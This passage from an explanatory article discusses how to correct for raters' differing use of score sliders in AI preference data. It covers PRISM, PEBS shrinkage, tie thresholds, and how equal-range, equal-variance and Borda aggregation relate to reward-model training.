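Ranking the models by average raw score or by average z-score gave the same order, partly because the software assigned models at random. Each person rated about 14 of the 21 models, so a model's average could rise if generous raters happened to see it. But with more than 1,000 people and offsets that vary by 10.8 points, chance differences in who rated a model typically change its average by only about 0.2 points.

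In their study of welfare, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checked how other Americans had rated that model. They averaged each person's scores for a model before averaging across people, which, as they acknowledge, assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way. Depending on who was drawn, differences in offset would typically move a model's average by about 0.8 points in a group of 100 and 2.8 points in a group of 10, which could change the winner.

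Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that other Americans rated lower than the models chosen by representative groups. Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that raised the average rating among Americans as a whole but lowered it among non-white people. Offsets probably don't explain these losses, because each comparison is between the same people's ratings of different models. Kirk and colleagues also found similar results when they repeated the study with a measure that depends only on order, namely how often a person gave a model the top score when it appeared. The best model on this measure got the top score only 45% of the time.

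### When two scores count as a tie

Most reward models train on pairs of responses, so a developer must decide how far apart two scores have to be before they count as a preference. Kirk and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which two or three models gave the same person the same response. Scores for these identical responses differed by 5.8 points on average, although the median difference was 1. They recommend a threshold between 5 and 10 points. At 5 points, 20% of PRISM's comparisons between models are ties. Changing the threshold hardly affected the rankings of the best and worst models but reordered those in the middle.

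These repeats probably understate the noise, because the identical responses appeared on the same screen and people could notice the match and set both sliders alike. Their scores might have differed more if the second copy had appeared an hour later.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) turned PRISM into a benchmark for predicting individual users' preferences. They formed every possible pair from the responses a user saw at each turn and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. They kept only users with at least five pairs. After further filters, 16,705 pairs remained.

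A fixed threshold removes more pairs from raters who use little of the scale, as the earlier example with Ana and Ben showed. A threshold set for each rater might avoid this. Suppose Ana scores four responses 0, 30, 60 and 100 on a slider from 0 to 100. Ben has the same opinions but stays between 40 and 60, so he scores them 40, 46, 52 and 60. Each rater's four scores could supply six pairs.

| Smallest gap that counts as a preference | Ana's pairs | Ben's pairs |
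|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6 | 6 |
| 10 points | 6 | 3 |
| 15 points | 6 | 1 |
| 10% of the rater's own range | 6 | 6 |

With a threshold of 10 points, a dataset with equal numbers of people like Ana and Ben would get two-thirds of its pairs from people like Ana. If Ben rated only these four responses, requiring at least five pairs per user would then exclude him.

The 10% in Ryan and colleagues' rule could mean 10 points or a tenth of the higher score. Under the second reading, Ben keeps all six pairs, because his smallest gap, 6 points, is more than a tenth of 52. But if he scored the responses more generously, at 80, 86, 92 and 100, he would keep only three. This kind of percentage rule therefore discards more pairs from raters with a high offset, as well as from those with a small stretch.

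A threshold based on each rater's own range treats Ana and Ben alike, but it works well only if cautious raters like Ben also make smaller random errors. Ben's threshold would be 2 points and Ana's 10. Suppose the random error in every score has a standard deviation of 3 points. When Ben finds two responses equally good, his scores will still differ by at least 2 points about 64% of the time, and the developer will record a false preference each time. Ana's rate of false preferences will be about 2%. If Ben's errors are a fifth the size of Ana's, as his range is, his rate will also be about 2%.

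The size of a person's errors is therefore a better basis for a threshold than their range, but measuring it requires repeated ratings from each person, and PRISM has accidental repeats from only 42 people. Without such data, a low fixed threshold at least keeps more of the cautious raters' pairs. Recording ties as half a win for each side, as Kirk and colleagues did in effect, also keeps these raters in the data, but it makes Ben look indifferent where he has a mild preference.

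### PEBS step by step

PEBS is meant to predict the scores themselves. Raj first trained one reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from PRISM, pooling all the raters. For people whose data was not used in training, this model picked the preferred response 64% of the time.

The second step fits an offset and a stretch to each person's scores, using the reward model's output in place of the person's own evaluation. Raj subtracts the average reward of the responses the person rated from that output, so the offset $a_i$ is the person's average score. This step covered 1,394 people with at least six ratings each.

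With only six ratings, a person's line is unreliable. The third step therefore estimates how much people's offsets really differ, by taking the variance of the fitted offsets and subtracting the part that chance would produce. The fourth step moves each offset towards the population average $\bar a$:

$$\tilde a_i = \omega_i a_i + (1-\omega_i)\,\bar a, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{D}{D+V_i}$$

$D$ is the variance of the real differences between people, and $V_i$ is the squared uncertainty of person $i$'s own estimate. PEBS applies the same method, which statisticians call shrinkage, to the stretch, using a separate $D$ and $V_i$ for it.

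On PRISM, $D$ is 115.7 for the offset and $V_i$ is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose the population average is 60 and one person's ratings average 80. After six ratings, $\omega_i$ is 0.56, so PEBS sets their offset at 71. After 49 ratings, roughly PRISM's average, $\omega_i$ is 0.91 and the offset is 78. The stretch is harder to estimate, and PEBS gives a weight of only about 0.2 to the least reliable individual estimate.

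### What the correction improves

Raj repeatedly fitted the lines to four-fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest. The typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrinkage. The table shows how much each part contributes.

| Fitted to each rater | Reduction in error compared with one common line |
|---|---|
| Stretch, with shrinkage | 0.74% |
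| Offset and stretch, without shrinkage | 7.02% |
| Offset, with shrinkage | 7.46% |
| Offset and stretch, with shrinkage | 8.58% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the offset. Correcting it helps even when the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they contain no information about the responses, because the correction relies only on some people giving high scores. Fitting only the offset, with shrinkage, does slightly better than fitting both offset and stretch without it, because the unshrunk stretches are so noisy. But on PluriHarms, a collection of harm ratings by 100 people, correcting only the offset or only the stretch made predictions worse, while correcting both reduced the error by 9.66%.

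The reward model picked the response that people preferred in 68.34% of pairs, with or without PEBS. This follows from Raj's proof that rescaling with a positive stretch cannot change the order of one person's predicted scores. After shrinkage, the stretch was negative for only one of the 1,394 people, and this did not change the accuracy.

PEBS improved the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to people's choices, reducing the average loss by 5.7%. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of people account for the gain. Raj attributes the gain to people with unusual offsets, but an offset cancels out when the formula subtracts one reward from the other, so the gain must come from the stretch. Most of PEBS's improvement in predicting scores is irrelevant to a developer who trains on pairs from the same rater.

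The 8.58% is also somewhat optimistic, because a random split can put responses from the same conversation in both the fitting data and the test data. When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a method that sorts users into learned types, achieved 8.13% on that stricter test, perhaps because it can also learn what different people like. Even with PEBS, the typical error on the random split is more than 23 points, so differences in offset and stretch explain only a small part of why scores are hard to predict.

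PEBS made predictions better for 71.9% of people and worse for 28.1%. Its shrinkage moves people with few ratings the most toward the common line, so if they come mainly from underrepresented groups, those groups will look more like everyone else than they are. Raj recommends checking for this. PEBS did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line.

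The stretch can also reflect a difference in taste. PEBS measures it against a reward model trained on everyone's ratings, so someone who uses the whole slider but likes responses that most people dislike will have a stretch near zero, or even negative. Moving that person's stretch towards the average assumes that they agree with the majority more than their ratings suggest. Raj finds that most of the variation in stretch on PRISM comes from differences in what people value.

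### Region and culture

Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English predict people's offsets or stretches. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Region did not significantly predict either, so a correction for each region would have achieved little on PRISM.

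This result doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys described earlier, in which differences between countries accounted for 6% to 15% of the variance in response styles. With almost 1,400 people, the test would easily have detected a regional effect of 6% on the offset. But the surveys compared individual countries, while PRISM's regions combine countries with different habits or mostly represent one country. For example, 94% of its Middle Eastern participants are from Israel. The offset also reflects both scale use and satisfaction, so the two could cancel out if people in one region rate generously but the models serve them badly.

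The sample is a larger problem. PRISM participants use the internet regularly, take paid studies and converse in English, and most are white and Western. An Indonesian who takes online studies in English may rate more like a British participant than like an Indonesian who neither speaks English nor takes online studies. PRISM can show that raters who share a language and a recruitment website differ greatly from one another, but its lack of a regional effect is weak evidence about people it could not recruit, including anyone who speaks no English.

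Using one language avoids translating the labels, but some research on emotional labels suggests that the words may still feel weaker to people who learned English later in life. Raj's test showed no sign that fluency mattered, though few people with poor English would have joined.

Comparing the models within each region avoids offsets, because the rankings come from each person's own scores for pairs of models. Relative to the ranking for all participants, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants born in African countries, while Llama-7B fell seven in Asia. Chance could explain these changes, because the middle of the ranking also changed a lot between random groups of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model may have risen because people in that region asked questions it handled well.

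### Using written explanations

PEBS uses only the scores. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to learn more from what raters wrote. Eight crowdworkers judged whether AI answers about news articles were complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and explained each judgment. For an answer about sherpas, some raters chose "minor" and others "major", although several of them noted the same omission, that the sherpas might not return. These raters seem to have agreed about the answer but drawn the line between the categories in different places.

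Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the label, the explanation and a set of scoring rules, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. The rules were to deduct 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part. The average score was 78.6 for the label "minor" and 50.9 for "major", compared with 70 and 30 in a simple fixed conversion. GPT-4's scores were closer than the fixed ones to those of three experts who applied the same rules to the explanations.

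Agreement between the crowdworkers stayed about the same. This is weak evidence about whether the method removed differences in scale use, because Wadhwa and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is unaffected when a rater scores everything higher or lower or spreads scores over a wider or narrower range.

The method assumes that a correct answer exists, so it suits questions about an article better than PRISM's topics. To score answers to "Does God exist?", someone would have to write rules for how serious it is to leave out an argument for or against, and their opinion would replace the raters'. PRISM's participants wrote about 29 words of feedback per conversation, but it covered the conversation as a whole, not each response. People who write English less easily would also give the language model less information.

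### Ratings and rankings from the same people

Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants from 52 countries returned for the experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They talked to four models side by side in each of four conversations, then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

Two of the four models were trained on preference pairs from PRISM with DPO, which uses only the order of a person's scores. One was adapted to each participant, and the other was trained on everyone's pairs together. After the first response, participants chose the adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model given a description of the participant in its instructions 17.7%. PRISM's pairs were therefore useful for training, but adapting to individuals added little. Some of the advantage comes from length, however, because the two trained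 models wrote longer responses and people tended to choose those.

The experiment also tests one of the original reasons for using a slider, that ratings can be converted into rankings later. Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given for the same conversations. The two rankings had the same top model in only 68.8% of cases. Their average rank correlation was 0.57, meaning about 79% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. So converting ratings into pairs produces some preferences that the rater would contradict in the same sitting.

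Participants rated the adapted version 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. This difference was very small but statistically significant, while participants did not rank the adapted version first significantly more often. Offsets cancel out of the rating difference, but people who spread their scores widely count for more in it.

A developer could use both answers to choose a better tie threshold. They could check how large the gap between two of Ben's scores has to be before it reliably agrees with his ranking, and treat smaller gaps as ties. Four conversations with four models each give at most 24 pairs per person, too few for a precise individual threshold, so the developer would need to shrink each person's estimate towards the average, as PEBS does with offsets.

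## Three proposals for giving every rater equal weight

Anyone who adds up several people's ratings gives each person some weight, whether or not they choose it deliberately. Suppose the total for option $j$ is

$$S_j=\sum_i w_i\,x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score and $w_i$ is the rater's weight. Adding raw scores sets every weight to 1, so people who spread their scores widely move the total further. Range normalization sets the weight to 1 divided by the gap between the person's highest and lowest scores, and z-scoring sets it to 1 divided by their standard deviation. Economists and philosophers have long argued about which weights treat people equally, though they usually had voters, citizens or moral theories in mind.

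In this example, Ana, Ben and a third invented rater, Eva, score four options from 0 to 100. The lower rows show the totals under four rules.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Eva | 90 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Raw sum | **230** | 160 | 60 | 90 |
| Equal range | 1.90 | **2.00** | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Equal variance | **1.49** | 1.44 | −1.10 | −1.83 |
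| Equal ranks (Borda count) | 5.5 | **6.5** | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Only A and B ever win. Ana prefers A, while Ben and Eva prefer B, so the winner depends on how much weight each rule gives these three preferences.

| | Ana, for A | Ben, for B | Eva, for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal range | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal variance | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Equal ranks | 2 | 2 | 1 |

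Centring would not change the raw result. It subtracts 25 from each of Ana's scores, 50 from each of Ben's and 60 from each of Eva's, so every option loses 135 points and A still leads B by 70. Centring can change the winner only if people rate different options, as they did in the machine translation competitions.

### Equal range

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) propose applying range normalization to each person's utilities and then adding them. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) describes each person's weight as the inverse of their range. Ben's range is 20 and the other two have a range of 100, so each of his points counts five times as much as theirs.

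The argument for this rule starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of ranking three or more options can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones, avoid a dictator and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last condition requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens relax this condition, mainly so that the strength of people's preferences can count. Equal range is then the only rule that satisfies their conditions.

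*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler version, in which a planner can shift the probabilities of outcomes. Under equal range, moving one percentage point of probability from Ana's worst option to her best exactly offsets moving one percentage point from Ben's best option to his worst. Börgers and Choo derive this exchange rate from conditions such as treating everyone symmetrically and letting the trade-off between two people depend only on those two. They say they are describing what a planner's choices would reveal, and they do not argue that such a planner would be fair.

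These proofs concern utilities that represent choices between lotteries, and slider scores may not represent such choices. Eva gave D a score of 50, halfway between C and B. For that score to be a utility in this sense, she would have to be indifferent between getting D and tossing a coin for B or C, and a rating task doesn't test that. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also points out that willingness to take risks differs from strength of preference.

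The main practical objection is that a person's weight depends only on their highest and lowest scores. Suppose the developer adds a terrible fifth answer and all three raters give it 0. Ben's range grows from 20 to 60, and A now beats B by 2.57 to 2.00, although nobody has changed their rating of A or B.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair. One of them sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their scores add up to 1. In the original example, A wins under that rule by 1.38 to 0.92.

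### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reply in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that some of these rules are better than others at giving everyone an equal say, and they prefer the one that adds z-scores. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but think their arguments also apply to combining different people's preferences.

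They object that equal range favours people whose scores cluster at two levels. Ben's scores do, and after range normalization his standard deviation is 0.50, the largest possible, compared with 0.43 for Ana and 0.39 for Eva. Equal variance removes this advantage, and that is just enough for A to win.

To define an equal say, they imagine that everyone starts by rating all the options the same and has equal credit to spend on moving the scores apart. With ordinary straight-line distance, a rater with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ over $n$ options spends

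$$\sqrt{\sum_j (x_{ij}-m_i)^2}=s_i\sqrt{n}$$

If everyone rates the same number of options, equal spending means equal standard deviations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out the factor of $\sqrt n$, which matters if people rate different numbers of options. Equal spending would then require someone who rated 16 options to have half the standard deviation of someone who rated four.

The result also depends on how one measures distance. Using the largest single change in a score gives equal range again. Adding up the absolute changes gives a third rule, which divides by the average distance from the person's median. This rule chooses A more clearly, with preferences of 4.00 for A and 2.29 for B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore add a second argument, based on voting power. They ask how much a little extra weight for one theory would improve the expected decision by that theory's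 own standards, and show that only equal variance makes this improvement the same for all theories. They tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best of these methods.

Like equal range, this rule depends on which options people rate. Without C and D, everyone's two z-scores become 1 and −1, and B wins by two votes to one. Applied separately to each pair, the method is majority voting, which can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

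Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a theory's spread over all the choices that might arise, not separately for each choice. For chatbot ratings, this would mean computing one standard deviation per person across all prompts. If Ben sees little difference between four jokes but a huge difference between four answers about a drug dose, his scores for the drug answers should count for more. Standardizing each prompt separately would give his scores for the jokes the same weight.

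### Equal ranks

The Borda count ignores the sizes of the gaps. Each rater gives an option one point for every option they scored lower and half a point for every tie:

$$S_j=\sum_i\left(L_{ij}+\tfrac12 T_{ij}\right)$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of options that rater $i$ scored below $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the number of other options they scored the same as $j$. Ana therefore gives 3 points to A and 1 point to each of the others.

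The argument for equal steps between ranks comes from Borda's *On elections by ballot*, published in 1784. If a voter ranks B between A and C, we have no reason to think that B is closer to one than to the other, so both steps should count the same. And because all voters are equal, a given place should be worth the same on every ballot. Borda also showed that an option's points match the total number of votes it would win in one-on-one contests against the others. In his example with 21 voters, the candidate with the most first places, eight, wins 16 of these votes, while the candidate with six first places wins 26.

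Borda's argument for equal steps assumes we know only the order. Slider scores give us more information, even if the numbers are distorted. Eva places B only 10 points above A but 50 above D, yet the Borda count puts D just one step below A.

Borda's contemporary Condorcet objected that the method can reject an option that would beat each of the others head-to-head. Barnett's *The French Connection* describes his example, in which 41 of 81 voters prefer A to B and 60 prefer A to C. B still gets more points than A, because 39 voters rank B first and 31 rank it second, while 31 rank A first and 39 rank it second.

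The Borda count's ranking of two options also depends on where voters place other options. In Maskin's example, 45% of voters rank the options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y wins by 255 to 245, although nobody has changed their order of x and y.

Maskin defends this because an option ranked between two others suggests that the voter sees a larger gap between them. He proves that this holds on average if we have no prior reason to expect one option to be valued differently from another. That assumption would be reasonable for answers drawn at random from one chatbot. It would fail if a developer added several near-copies of an answer, because the copies could rank between two other answers and push them further apart without showing that anyone cares more about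 the difference.

### A cautious rater or an indifferent one

As before, Ben's narrow spread could come from caution or near-indifference. If Ana's and Eva's points count equally, B wins only if each of Ben's points counts for more than 4.5 of theirs. Equal range counts each as five. That would be right if Ben were very cautious, but if he uses the scale as Ana does, it exaggerates a mild preference.

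The problem is worst when a rater is almost indifferent between the options. If Ben gives every option 50, he has no effect on the result under any of these rules. If he accidentally gives B 51, both equal range and equal variance count that one point as strongly as Ana's 100-point preference for A. The Borda count gives the one-point difference the same two steps.

Whether this is a mistake depends partly on the purpose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish between finding out how preferences really compare and rescaling them because fairness requires it. Elections give a full vote to people who barely care who wins, and a public consultation could reasonably do the same. But that argument supports counting weak preferences but not random errors. Voters with no preference can abstain, so raters should at least be able to record a tie.

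A developer who wants to measure strength of preference needs more information about Ben. The terrible fifth answer that caused problems for equal range could help, because a cautious rater might still give it 30 while an indifferent one would give it 0. Repeated ratings would show whether his 20-point gaps are larger than his usual errors. Without these checks, shrinking his estimated stretch towards the average, as PEBS does, would at least avoid the most extreme weights.

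The same uncertainty applies to whole countries. If people in one country stay near the middle of the scale out of habit, equalizing the spread of ratings restores influence they lose in a raw average. But if they rate everything alike because a chatbot answers equally badly in their language, it turns trivial differences between bad answers into strong preferences.

### Standardizing by person, by country or over everyone

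An analyst can compute the standard deviation for each person, for each country or over the pooled sample. Suppose two countries have two raters each, with personal standard deviations of 35 and 5 in the first country and 7 and 1 in the second. If the analyst first centres each person's scores, the countries' standard deviations are 25 and 5. The table shows each person's share of the total spread, a rough measure of their influence on a sum of scores.

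| Divide by the standard deviation of | First country, wide | First country, narrow | Second country, wide | Second country, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pooled sample | 73% | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| The country | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| The person | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Pooled standardization divides everyone's scores by the same number, so it leaves the raw weights unchanged and the first country keeps 83% of the influence. Standardizing by country gives the two countries equal influence but leaves large inequalities among the raters within each.

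None of these methods corrects for different numbers of raters. If the second country had ten times as many people, it would have ten times the influence it has here. The analyst also has to centre each person's scores before computing a country's standard deviation. Otherwise, in a country with both generous and strict raters, the differences in their offsets increase the standard deviation, and everyone there loses influence.

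Treating each country as a single rater is a different method, and it can change the winner. Suppose Ana is the only rater from one country, and Ben and Eva come from another. Under equal range, Ben's and Eva's scores add up to 0.9 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0.5 for D. If the analyst rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1 and then adds Ana's scores, A beats B by 1.27 to 1.00. Without the second rescaling, B wins as before.

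Börgers and Choo discuss a condition from Dhillon's work that rules out such reversals by requiring the result to stay the same when a subgroup combines its preferences first. An analyst who wants people to count equally should therefore add the countries' totals without rescaling them. Rescaling gives countries equal weight, but it also strengthens the small preference that remains when people in a country mostly disagree.

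### Exaggerating to win

Raw averaging rewards people who exaggerate. If Eva lowers her score for A from 90 to 0, the totals become 140 for A and 160 for B, and she gets her first choice. Ben could achieve the same by giving A 0 and B 100. Ana can't respond, because she already uses the whole scale in favour of A. Maskin considers rules that count scores more vulnerable than rules that use rankings, because exaggeration helps even when there are only two options.

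Equal range removes that incentive when there are two options, because everyone's scores become 0 and 1 however much they exaggerate. With more options, raters can still gain by exaggerating how good or bad the middle ones are. *Comparing Utilities*, an online essay, suggests that strategic raters would give every option either 0 or 1, which turns the method into approval voting.

Under equal variance, a rater's best strategy is to score the two leading options differently and place all the others midway between them. If Eva scores A, B, C and D at 0, 100, 50 and 50, her preference for B over A grows from 0.25 to 2.83, which is enough for B to win. Under the Borda count, Ana could rank B below C and D, which would turn B's lead into a tie.

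*Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences is either vulnerable to lying or makes one person a dictator. But lying need not produce a terrible result. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies people who use equal-range normalization to divide goods and can misreport their preferences. One stable outcome is the division they would have reached by trading from equal budgets.

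Paid annotators probably have little reason to exaggerate, since they rarely know how a developer will combine their scores. Participants in a public consultation on AI might have more reason to, especially if they expect the result to affect a product they use.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A developer who trains on comparisons may end up using something close to the Borda count without choosing it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the usual Bradley–Terry training ranks options in the order of their Borda counts when the reward model doesn't know who made each comparison. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of winning against the other options, with ties counting as half a win.

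The reason is that training matches the number of wins the model predicts to the number in the data. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite, the best reward $r_a$ for each option $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people chose $a$ over $b$. The left side rises with $r_a$, so an option that wins more often gets a higher reward.

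In the example, A wins 61% of its comparisons and B wins 72%, so B gets the higher reward. A model trained to predict the same three people's raw scores would instead learn their averages, 76.7 for A and 53.3 for B, and give A the higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show what comparisons can miss, using the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose that leaving out the grant makes 80% of users better off by 5 points each and the other 20% worse off by 50 points each. Including it is better by 6 points on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't conclude that averages are always better, because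 serving a few people with extreme preferences can be dangerous.

Comparisons and averages usually put options in the same order if people's disagreements with the average vary independently and in the same way for every option. That condition would fail if people from different countries agreed about cooking advice but were sharply divided about religion.

The result approximates real training. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any option any reward, and an equal chance of comparing any two options. In practice, developers mostly compare answers to the same prompt, and people who supply more pairs get more weight. In a true Borda count, every voter ranks all the options. Tie thresholds add to this imbalance when they remove more pairs from cautious raters.

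Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred the unsafe answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Choosing answers by the low end of the predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method would detect differences between cultures.

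Later research on voting has strengthened the case for the Borda count. Maskin proves that it is the only rule that satisfies a weaker independence condition and several mild conditions, such as treating all voters and all options alike. The weaker condition lets the ranking of two options depend on how many others each person places between them. Maskin's proof assumes a continuous population of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to a finite number. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that rules far from Borda's can satisfy the weaker independence condition with three candidates, but not with four or more.

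These results concern voters who rank all the options. They support pooled comparisons less strongly when each rater sees only a few answers, because the number of answers the rater would place between two others is then mostly unknown.
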